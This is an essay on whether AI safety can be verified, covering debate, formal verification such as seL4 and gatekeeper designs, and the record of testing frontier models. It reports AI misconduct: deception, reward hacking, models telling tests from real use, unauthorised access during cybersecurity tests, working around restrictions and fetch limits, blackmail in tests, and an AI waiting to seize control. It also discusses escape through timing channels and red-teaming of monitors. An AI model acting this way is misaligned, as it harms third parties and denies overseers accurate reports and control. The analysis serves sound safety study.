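No experiment can yet test human judges with debaters that greatly outperform everyone at everything. Engels and colleagues extrapolate by assuming that ability in each game never levels off, and nobody knows whether that is true. If a debate always ended in a point that people could judge reliably, and the honest debater were as capable as the dishonest one, a larger gap in ability between the debaters and the judge might do little harm. But a superintelligence could find errors in human judgement that no current model has found, and some disputes might depend on concepts that people cannot understand. The two debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge, which Engels and colleagues did not study.

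Developers could try to keep the gap in ability between judge and judged small by having each generation of AI judge the next. Kenton and colleagues consider this a plausible way for AI development to proceed, and their experiment is closer to it than to people judging a superintelligence. People would still need reasons to trust the first judge and every later one.

Even a perfect judge would answer only the questions debated. For AIs that act in the world, Irving and colleagues suggest holding a debate about each action during training, after which the AI could act without debating. The judge would then assess many single actions rather than whether the AI will ever do serious harm, but this approach relies on the AI continuing to behave as it did in training.

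Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of whether debate training can change an AI that sets out to mislead. They told the model to give wrong answers, but it soon began to ignore the instruction because correct answers won more debates. They have not tested a model that had learned to deceive. Such a model might give correct answers while a judge was watching and behave differently when it had the chance.

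## Could a superintelligent system be designed so that it can be verified?

Developers who train an AI through debate have to hope that it will behave the same way when nobody is judging. They could instead build the system so that they can prove limits on what it can do, whatever goals it has learned. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to methods that must work for every possible program, and engineers can discard any design they can't prove safe.

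### An operating-system kernel with a proof

Engineers have already designed operating system kernels that can be verified. A kernel is the core of the system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another, so a bug in it can expose everything else on the computer. The first kernel with verified code, Kit, had only about 300 lines. About two decades later, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia verified seL4, which people can use in real products.

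According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which instructs the processor more directly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. People wrote it by hand, and a computer checked it. Klein writes in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that the work took about 25 person-years, of which about 12 went into verifying the kernel itself and most of the rest into new tools. Klein estimated that the same team could verify a similar kernel in eight to ten person-years.

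The proof shows that the C code never does anything that a precise description of the kernel forbids. One consequence is that seL4 has no buffer overflows, a common type of bug in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. But the proof holds only under certain assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out. They include the following:

- The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
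- The assembly code is correct, and so are the 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory.
- Information travels only through the channels in the model. (Only the proof that secrets don't leak needs this assumption.)

The seL4 project knows that the last assumption is false, because one program could signal to another through the timing of its actions. The project thinks engineers could in theory remove all the assumptions specific to the kernel, but that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, such as the assumption that no cosmic ray changes the contents of the memory.

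seL4 is tiny compared with most software, and *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the verified kernel. But a small verified program can confine a large unverified one. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. It runs copies of Linux, with about a million lines of code each, and the security argument assumes that these copies will do everything they can to leak secrets. People need to trust only seL4 and a manager program of about 2,000 lines, which wipes one copy of Linux before it connects another to the other network. Klein's team had built the device but not yet finished the proof.

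### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending this approach to everything an AI could use to cause a catastrophe. Chips would run only programs that came with a proof that they met the chip's requirements. DNA synthesisers, drones and weapons laboratories would also require a proof before they operated. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker, and people would set the requirements. A terrorist who wanted to use AI to release a virus would then have to get past the design software, the chips it runs on, the synthesiser and the drones.

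Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks for learning, then extracting what a network has learned as ordinary code and proving things about the code. They consider the inner workings of large networks too messy for anyone to prove much about them directly. They expect the code to run no slower than the network, because they think the advantage of networks lies in learning rather than in running what they have learned.

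In a toy example that Tegmark describes in *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then proved that the program's method works for all numbers, not just those in the training data. But people already knew how to write a program that adds, and nobody has extracted a program with the abilities of a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that converting that much knowledge into code might require an AI as capable as people, and that by then it could be too late.

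"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues, in part, that if a finite computer system has no proof of safety, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. This is correct, because if the system were safe, a list of everything it could do would be a proof. But that list could be far too long for anyone to write, so failing to find a proof does not show that the system has a flaw. The argument is a good reason to choose designs that have short proofs.

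### A worked example with a water tank

The framework that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI" can be applied to an AI that nobody understands, because the verifier can approve or block each of the AI's actions before it takes effect. Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a town's water tank. Once a minute, it chooses how much the water should rise, from 0 to 5 cm. The three parts of the framework could be:

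- The specification is that the water must never be more than 100 cm deep.
- The world model says that the water rises by at most the amount the AI chooses, that the town may use any amount of water, and that the depth sensor is wrong by at most 1 cm.
- The verifier adds the sensor reading, 1 cm for sensor error and the AI's chosen rise. If the total is 100 cm or less, it allows the choice. Otherwise, it shuts the valve.

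If the sensor reads 97 cm, for example, the verifier allows a rise of 2 cm but blocks a rise of 3 cm.

The certificate is a short proof that if the water is at most 100 cm deep now, it will be at most 100 cm deep a minute later. If the verifier allows the AI's choice, the depth can't pass 100 cm, even if the sensor reads 1 cm too low and nobody uses any water. If the verifier shuts the valve, the water doesn't rise. So if the water starts at or below 100 cm, it will never rise above 100 cm.

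The proof holds whatever the AI's goals are, and nobody has to predict how much water the town will use, because the model allows for every amount. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, since people are too complicated to predict accurately. The model would include everything a person might do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe in every case.

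Even though every step of the proof is valid, the specification lets the AI keep the valve shut until the town's tank is empty. Rain, which the model leaves out, could also make an open tank overflow. Adding rain to the model would show that no valve setting can guarantee safety, so the engineers would have to change the design, perhaps by adding a roof.

### Where the research stands

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this kind of work with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme, first led by David Dalrymple, set out in 2024 to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", like the one on the water tank.

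The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency dropped its plan to fund specialised AI because general-purpose models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds tools that help AI agents produce verified software, and funds eight cybersecurity projects. It is due to end in late 2027.

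Verified software has a good record in cybersecurity. Ammann writes that in an American defence programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But ARIA's new focus means its programme will probably reveal more about how to secure ordinary software than about how to contain a superintelligence.

AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that verified software is rare mainly because people have had to write the proofs by hand, and that general coding agents such as Claude Code now write them better than specialised systems do. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used such agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, in 102 days. The proof covers the exact bytes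 that the processor runs. It shows that the kernel doesn't crash, but not yet that every program keeps making progress or that programs can't leak data to one another. The researchers didn't have to read the proof, but they wrote about three times as much text to the agents as the paper contains.

An even larger project followed in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length, which is 900 times that of the seL4 proof. Klein's team proved that the seL4 kernel's code matches a full description of what it should do, which is generally harder than proving a particular security property. Even so, AI is removing a contingent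 limit on verification, the labour of writing proofs.

People still have to decide what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Mathematicians have a similar problem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that people need to run certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically.

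### Can anyone specify harm?

The water tank's specification was easy to write because it mentioned only depth, but nobody has a precise definition of harm.

Developers could use something measurable in place of harm, but a powerful AI might find ways to satisfy the measure without preventing the harm. For example, if they measured harm by the number of people admitted to hospital, the AI could lower that number by closing hospitals. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be very accurate to withstand an AI that is good at planning.

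They suggest several ways to make the task easier. One is to set a stricter requirement than necessary, so that every system that meets it is safe, even if some safe systems fail. For example, a DNA synthesiser could make only sequences on an approved list, and checking a sequence against the list doesn't require a theory of harm. Another is to specify what the whole system must do rather than what each part must do. For a car, a collision is much easier to define than correct recognition of a pedestrian. AI could also help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two drafts give different answers, so that people can decide which they prefer.

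The lack of a specification is therefore a limit that could be overcome for particular disasters, but it is permanent for harm in general if nothing settles which borderline cases count as harm. A specification could forbid all the borderline cases, but the AI would then be unable to help with many ordinary requests. Forbidding only a list of disasters would be less restrictive, but a superintelligence might cause one that nobody had thought to list.

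### The gap between the model and the world

Even with a perfect specification, a proof applies to a model and not directly to the world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They had no proof that the computer's transistors would work, let alone that the rover would land safely.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They want to extend proofs down to the hardware and have each device erase its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Somebody would still have to inspect each machine to confirm that it matches the one in the proof.

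*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more fundamental doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the best current theories are almost certainly accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This is convincing for the water tank, since a new theory of gravity wouldn't make it overflow. It is less convincing for a superintelligence that does physics research, because it might find effects that the model leaves out.

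Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Developers could approve an AI for a limited time, after which it would have to pass verification again or shut down. Both measures make false assumptions easier to catch, but neither guarantees that anyone will catch them before they cause harm.

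This gap cannot be closed even in principle, because no proof can establish that its own assumptions are true of the world. Nobody will ever be mathematically certain that a physical system is safe. The same is true of bridges and aircraft, yet people have become very confident in those by testing the assumptions. A superintelligence would be a harder case because, unlike the wind acting on a bridge, it could search for a false assumption.

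### Are the necessary details obtainable?

Some world models would need enormous detail. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. For a new virus, this might require a model of how the human body would respond over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Mapping a cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what the proposal requires to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

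Better physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and say people would have to infer those facts from data, allowing cautiously for uncertainty.

They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to stop it. But the AI needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. A terrorist could develop a virus by trial and error, without a good model of the body. Even if the AI did have an accurate model, people might have no access to it, or no reason to trust it.

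Many guarantees don't need a detailed model of the world. The water tank's verifier works without predicting the town's demand, and a synthesiser with an approved list of sequences works without a model of the body, but the synthesiser couldn't make a new vaccine until somebody had tested its sequence and added it to the list.

The lack of biological knowledge isn't necessarily permanent, since the science is still improving. Some precise predictions will remain impossible because small uncertainties grow too quickly, as they do in the path of a pinball. Whether a safety proof needs such predictions depends on what engineers let the system do.

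### Would it still be a superintelligence?

The AI that controls the valve could be a superintelligence, but the system as a whole can only fill a tank. The table shows how much more people would have to specify and model if the AI were allowed to do more.

| What the AI may do | What people must specify | What the world model must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Set a valve | Safe water levels | The tank, its sensor and the weather |
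| Send proofs to an automatic checker | The statements to prove | The checker and the computer it runs on |
| Order DNA from an approved list | The list | The synthesiser |
| Advise people on any subject | Which effects on people are acceptable | People, and whatever they might do with the advice |

The second row of the table covers a lot of valuable work. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that would interact only with a theorem prover and know little about the outside world. It could be superhuman at mathematics and at writing software with a precise specification. But a superintelligence outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, including teaching, negotiating and giving advice, which work by changing what people think and do. Verifying a system that does these things falls under the last row, for which nobody has the specification or the model.

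Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing the network with verified code. People could then prove things about the AI's reasoning without having to block its actions one by one, but they would still need to state which effects on the world were acceptable.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that every method of containment gives up one of three things: the AI's freedom to change itself, a limit on how long verification takes, or the exactness of the guarantee. On this view, the theorems make the sacrifice permanent. Some sacrifice is indeed permanent, because a sound verifier will always block some safe actions, but the theorems don't determine how large it must be. A verifier that blocked one useful action in a million would be as consistent with them as one that blocked nearly everything.

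With present methods, making a system verifiable sacrifices a great deal of capability, and a system restricted enough for people to verify is not superintelligent as a whole. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports building verified tools but argues that they could not compete with generally capable AI. This claim is about incentives and could be true even if a verified superintelligence is possible.

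Running an unverified superintelligence inside a verified system is possible in principle, but every assumption in the proof then matters much more. The proof for the seL4 kernel, for example, does not cover signals sent through timing. A superintelligence trying to get out might look for such a channel, though a typical program would not.

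## Does the record suggest that the gap in verification is temporary?

Nobody can yet verify that anything close to a superintelligence is safe, but people have sometimes mistaken what science could not do yet for what it could never do. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. He reasoned that we can't collect samples from stars, and that we can learn only things like their positions, sizes and movements by looking at them.

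We have only the stars' light to go on, but it carries more information than Comte supposed. Each element gives off particular colours when hot and absorbs the same colours from light passing through it. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the Sun's spectrum two decades before Comte wrote, but nobody then knew what caused them. In 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff showed that some of these lines were in the same place as the bright lines from sodium in a flame, so the Sun's atmosphere must contain sodium. Within a few years, astronomers had identified elements in other stars the same way.

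Optimists have made the opposite mistake. In a speech in Königsberg in September 1930, the mathematician David Hilbert used Comte's error to argue that there are no unsolvable problems. Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in the same city the day before.

### Impossibilities that have held

The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775, and nobody has built one since. Physicists worked out the main reason in the 1840s. A machine that did useful work forever without fuel would have to put out more energy than it took in, which would violate the law of conservation of energy whatever the design. That law rests on evidence, while Turing's result about the halting problem is a proof, but both apply to every method, including those nobody has thought of. Comte had no such argument and concluded only that he saw no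 way for the methods he could imagine to work.

Even a proof that something is impossible rules out only the methods it covers. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, but someone who makes two marks on the ruler can do it.

Some limits on verifying AI are proven, as with the halting problem. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it is safe. The claim that nobody will ever verify any superintelligence is closer to Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Defenders of the claim about superintelligence have shown that many methods fall short, but not that every method must fail for every possible design.

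Yampolskiy's comparison of permanent control to perpetual motion would need a general law that rules out permanent control, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. One candidate is that small risks add up, but they make losing control almost certain only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. A constant 1% risk each year would make the loss almost certain within a thousand years. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all future years would be less than 2%. No known law prevents the risk from falling like that, though nobody has shown how to make it fall.

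A claim can resemble Comte's and still be true. In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond said that science would never explain how matter produces consciousness, and nobody has yet proved or refuted this. We also can't estimate from a few famous examples how often such claims turn out to be wrong. And AI is harder to study than stars in that it can change as the tools for studying it improve, and it can try to mislead researchers.

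### What official assessments say about testing

Evidence about AI itself is more useful than these analogies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main official review, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The report concludes that such gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

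The review also found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, according to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. Some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently. But AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that many safeguards were improving and that some kinds of failure, such as made-up facts, had become less common.

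These findings are about current tests, so they are compatible with either view of the future. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI website, reports a growing consensus that the gap "must be promptly closed". Policymakers evidently hope the gap is temporary, but that is not evidence that anyone can close it.

### Problems that tests caught

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people had expected the model to be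 much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, so OpenAI probably gave up something valuable by shelving it.

The case shows that tests can find serious faults and that a developer will sometimes act on them. It is weaker evidence about the models that pass. To know how reliable OpenAI's tests are, we would also need to know how many faulty models have passed them.

A month earlier, OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model because tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* explains that a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI says that by the time it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it had added an alignment check that can stop its own staff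 from using such a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had pointed out in January 2025 that testing at that stage matters because a model can do harm inside a company before anyone decides whether to release it.

Anthropic has also caught problems during training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that began to address notes in its code to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn a high score without doing the task. It discarded three days of training and changed the training environments, which give the model tasks and score the results. Anthropic noticed reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, only late in training, so its detection seems to have improved.

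But by the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic doesn't think that flawed environments are the only cause of misbehaviour, but the experiment identifies one cause that developers can look for and reduce. People who consider the science young would expect this kind of progress.

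### Misconduct that nobody noticed at the time

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

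The wider search is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to show how reliable it was. Even with only a 47% chance of catching each one, it would have caught all four about 5% of the time. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might be worse at finding other kinds of incident. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it might share weaknesses with the models it reviewed.

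In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, in which Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages

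Some of these cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

None of this suggests a permanent limit on verification. Evidence of the January incident went unnoticed in the transcripts for about seven months because nobody had looked in the right place. Anthropic admits that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and it has since added monitors that can stop a model during a test.

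It is harder to find out why a model did something. At the end of August, Anthropic had still not established how far the models had realised they were on the real internet, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs, even though it had the transcripts and could examine the models' internal activity. Transcripts may also become less useful if models learn to hide what they do, and METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour.

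### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators used to depend heavily on what a developer chose to show them and let them publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided access to the model and its unedited reasoning, but the company's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot block their reports. It can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

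METR spent most of an 11-week study examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team examined data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust.

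Access allowed METR to challenge Anthropic's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Embedded evaluators can help outsiders learn more of what a company knows, which is Anthropic's stated aim. That may not narrow the gap in verification, because the company itself may not know whether its AI is safe. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and METR says that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Still, outsiders can help a company learn about its systems. Anthropic might not have found the January incident if it had not been preparing transcripts for METR.

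Outsiders can also test a company's safeguards by attacking them. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. Later that year, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. In both cases, they found weaknesses the companies hadn't known about.

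### How would anyone know that the gap was closing?

The number of reported incidents would not be enough to show whether the gap is closing. It could fall because developers were searching less carefully or models were hiding more, and it could rise because developers were searching harder.

The share of faults that developers catch would be more informative, but it could also be misleading. Suppose they catch 80 out of 100 serious faults in one year and 900 out of 1,000 in the next. Their detection rate has risen from 80% to 90%, but they now miss 100 faults instead of 20.

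Experiments are more informative when somebody already knows the right answer. Kirchhoff could check what sodium's light looked like in a laboratory before looking for sodium in the Sun. Researchers can similarly plant faults in a model and see whether a team finds them. If the team found them as reliably in the most capable models as in the weakest, without raising more false alarms, checking would be keeping up with capability, at least for faults of that kind. Natural faults may be harder to find, so developers could also publish predictions of how often each new model will fail in real use, then compare them with the actual failure rates.

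METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes two further questions: whether a company's AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. Training could remove the visible misbehaviour but leave the tendency that causes it. For example, Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in tests where earlier models resorted to blackmail. The newer models may be safer in general, or developers may have fixed only the cases they knew about.

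There is no generally accepted measure of the verification gap. Even AI capabilities are hard to measure. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. Measures of what people can establish about safety cover only parts of the problem. One such measure, the size of the largest network in the annual verification competition, did not increase from 2025 to 2026.

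In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Repeating the assessment every year at the same companies, with the same methods, could show whether the evidence for safety was getting stronger as the agents became more capable. Until then, the best evidence about the trend is the finding by Bengio and colleagues that reliable testing before release has become harder. It suggests that the verification gap was widening in early 2026, although many of the failures that developers have since disclosed look fixable.

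## When does a temporary gap work like a permanent one?

Suppose people learn how to build a superintelligence in 2030 but don't learn how to verify that one is safe until 2040. Although the gap is temporary, anyone deciding in 2030 whether to switch the system on has no more evidence of its safety than if the gap were permanent. If the system causes an irreversible disaster in 2031, the verification method will come too late to prevent it.

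If every developer waited until 2040, people would lose ten years of the system's benefits but would not face its dangers. A contingent limit therefore has permanent effects only if somebody goes ahead without verification, or if waiting doesn't bring verification any closer.

### How soon could superintelligence arrive?

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The published evidence is mainly an index of benchmark scores, which has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier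 scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working for AI to double the overall pace:

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If better algorithms account for the whole acceleration, they must be arriving two to three times as fast as before.
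2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour must be larger by now, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12-fold. Cotra writes that if better AI keeps speeding up AI research, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period.

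Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone would make progress about 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling both would make it four times as fast. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also have a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends heavily on chips, whose supply governments could restrict.

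The METR report has already changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that 2027 will probably bring AI systems that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to superintelligence. Less than three months earlier, an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they infer from METR's figures had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. The speed-up also surprised the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

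Data from everyday work point to later dates. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models. Naam (2026) looks at the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and finds that extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times the figure inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure inside Google.

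If task lengths in real work doubled every four months, AI would make up a 33-fold difference in about 20 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay could be far longer. But if Scher and colleagues are right that a halt may need to last for decades, the delay would have to be very long for verification to come first.

Developers may also be slow to notice how much progress they have made. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", a threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A rule that requires extra safety work at a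 threshold gives little protection if the company can't tell whether it has reached the threshold.

### Illustration: a target that keeps moving

Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can do, measured by how long they take a person, starts at one hour and doubles every 4 months. The length of the tasks that people can verify also starts at one hour but doubles every 8 months.

| Months | AI can do | People can verify | Ratio |
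|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 4 |
| 24 | 64 hours | 8 hours | 8 |

After two years, people can verify tasks eight times as long as they could at the start, but AI can do tasks eight times as long as that. In month 48, people will be able to verify 64-hour tasks, but AI will be able to do 4,096-hour tasks. People can eventually verify the longest tasks each AI can do, but by then a newer AI can do tasks too long for them to verify.

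The four-month figure is realistic for benchmarks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports estimates of 4 and 4.5 months, and *METR Time Horizons* reports growth of about ten times a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The eight-month figure is invented because there is no accepted measure of what people can verify.

Verification could catch up by improving faster than capability. If verification's doubling time fell to 3 months after the first two years, while AI's stayed at 4 months, the gap would close in three more years. Capability growth might also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it probably would in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable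 Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in November.

We also can't work out how much work remains from a ratio of 8. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples of length might also mean unequal amounts of work for verifiers.

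Some kinds of verification, such as the water tank's verifier or a proof checker, don't have to keep up with the AI because they work equally well however clever it is. Keeping up is mainly a problem for tests and human judgement, which have to cover whatever the AI has become able to do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

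### When the first failure is final

Engineers usually learn from failures. Suppose a new technology has a 50% chance of failing each time somebody uses it, and people halve that chance by studying each failure. After nine failures, the chance is below 0.1%. But if the first failure kills everyone or leaves an AI permanently in control, the chance stays at 50% because people never get to apply its lessons.

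Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence to be like this. They think far tougher alignment problems will probably appear only in AIs so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

They would be wrong if weaker AIs failed in the same ways first, while people could still recover. Some failures do give early warning, such as the deception and cheating that developers have caught in today's models. But an AI that wanted control, and understood that trying too soon would fail, would have a reason to behave well until it could win. Studying its weaker predecessors would help only if they had the same tendency and showed it. Researchers can test for this by offering them a fake opportunity to seize control, but the test doesn't work on a model that recognises the fake.

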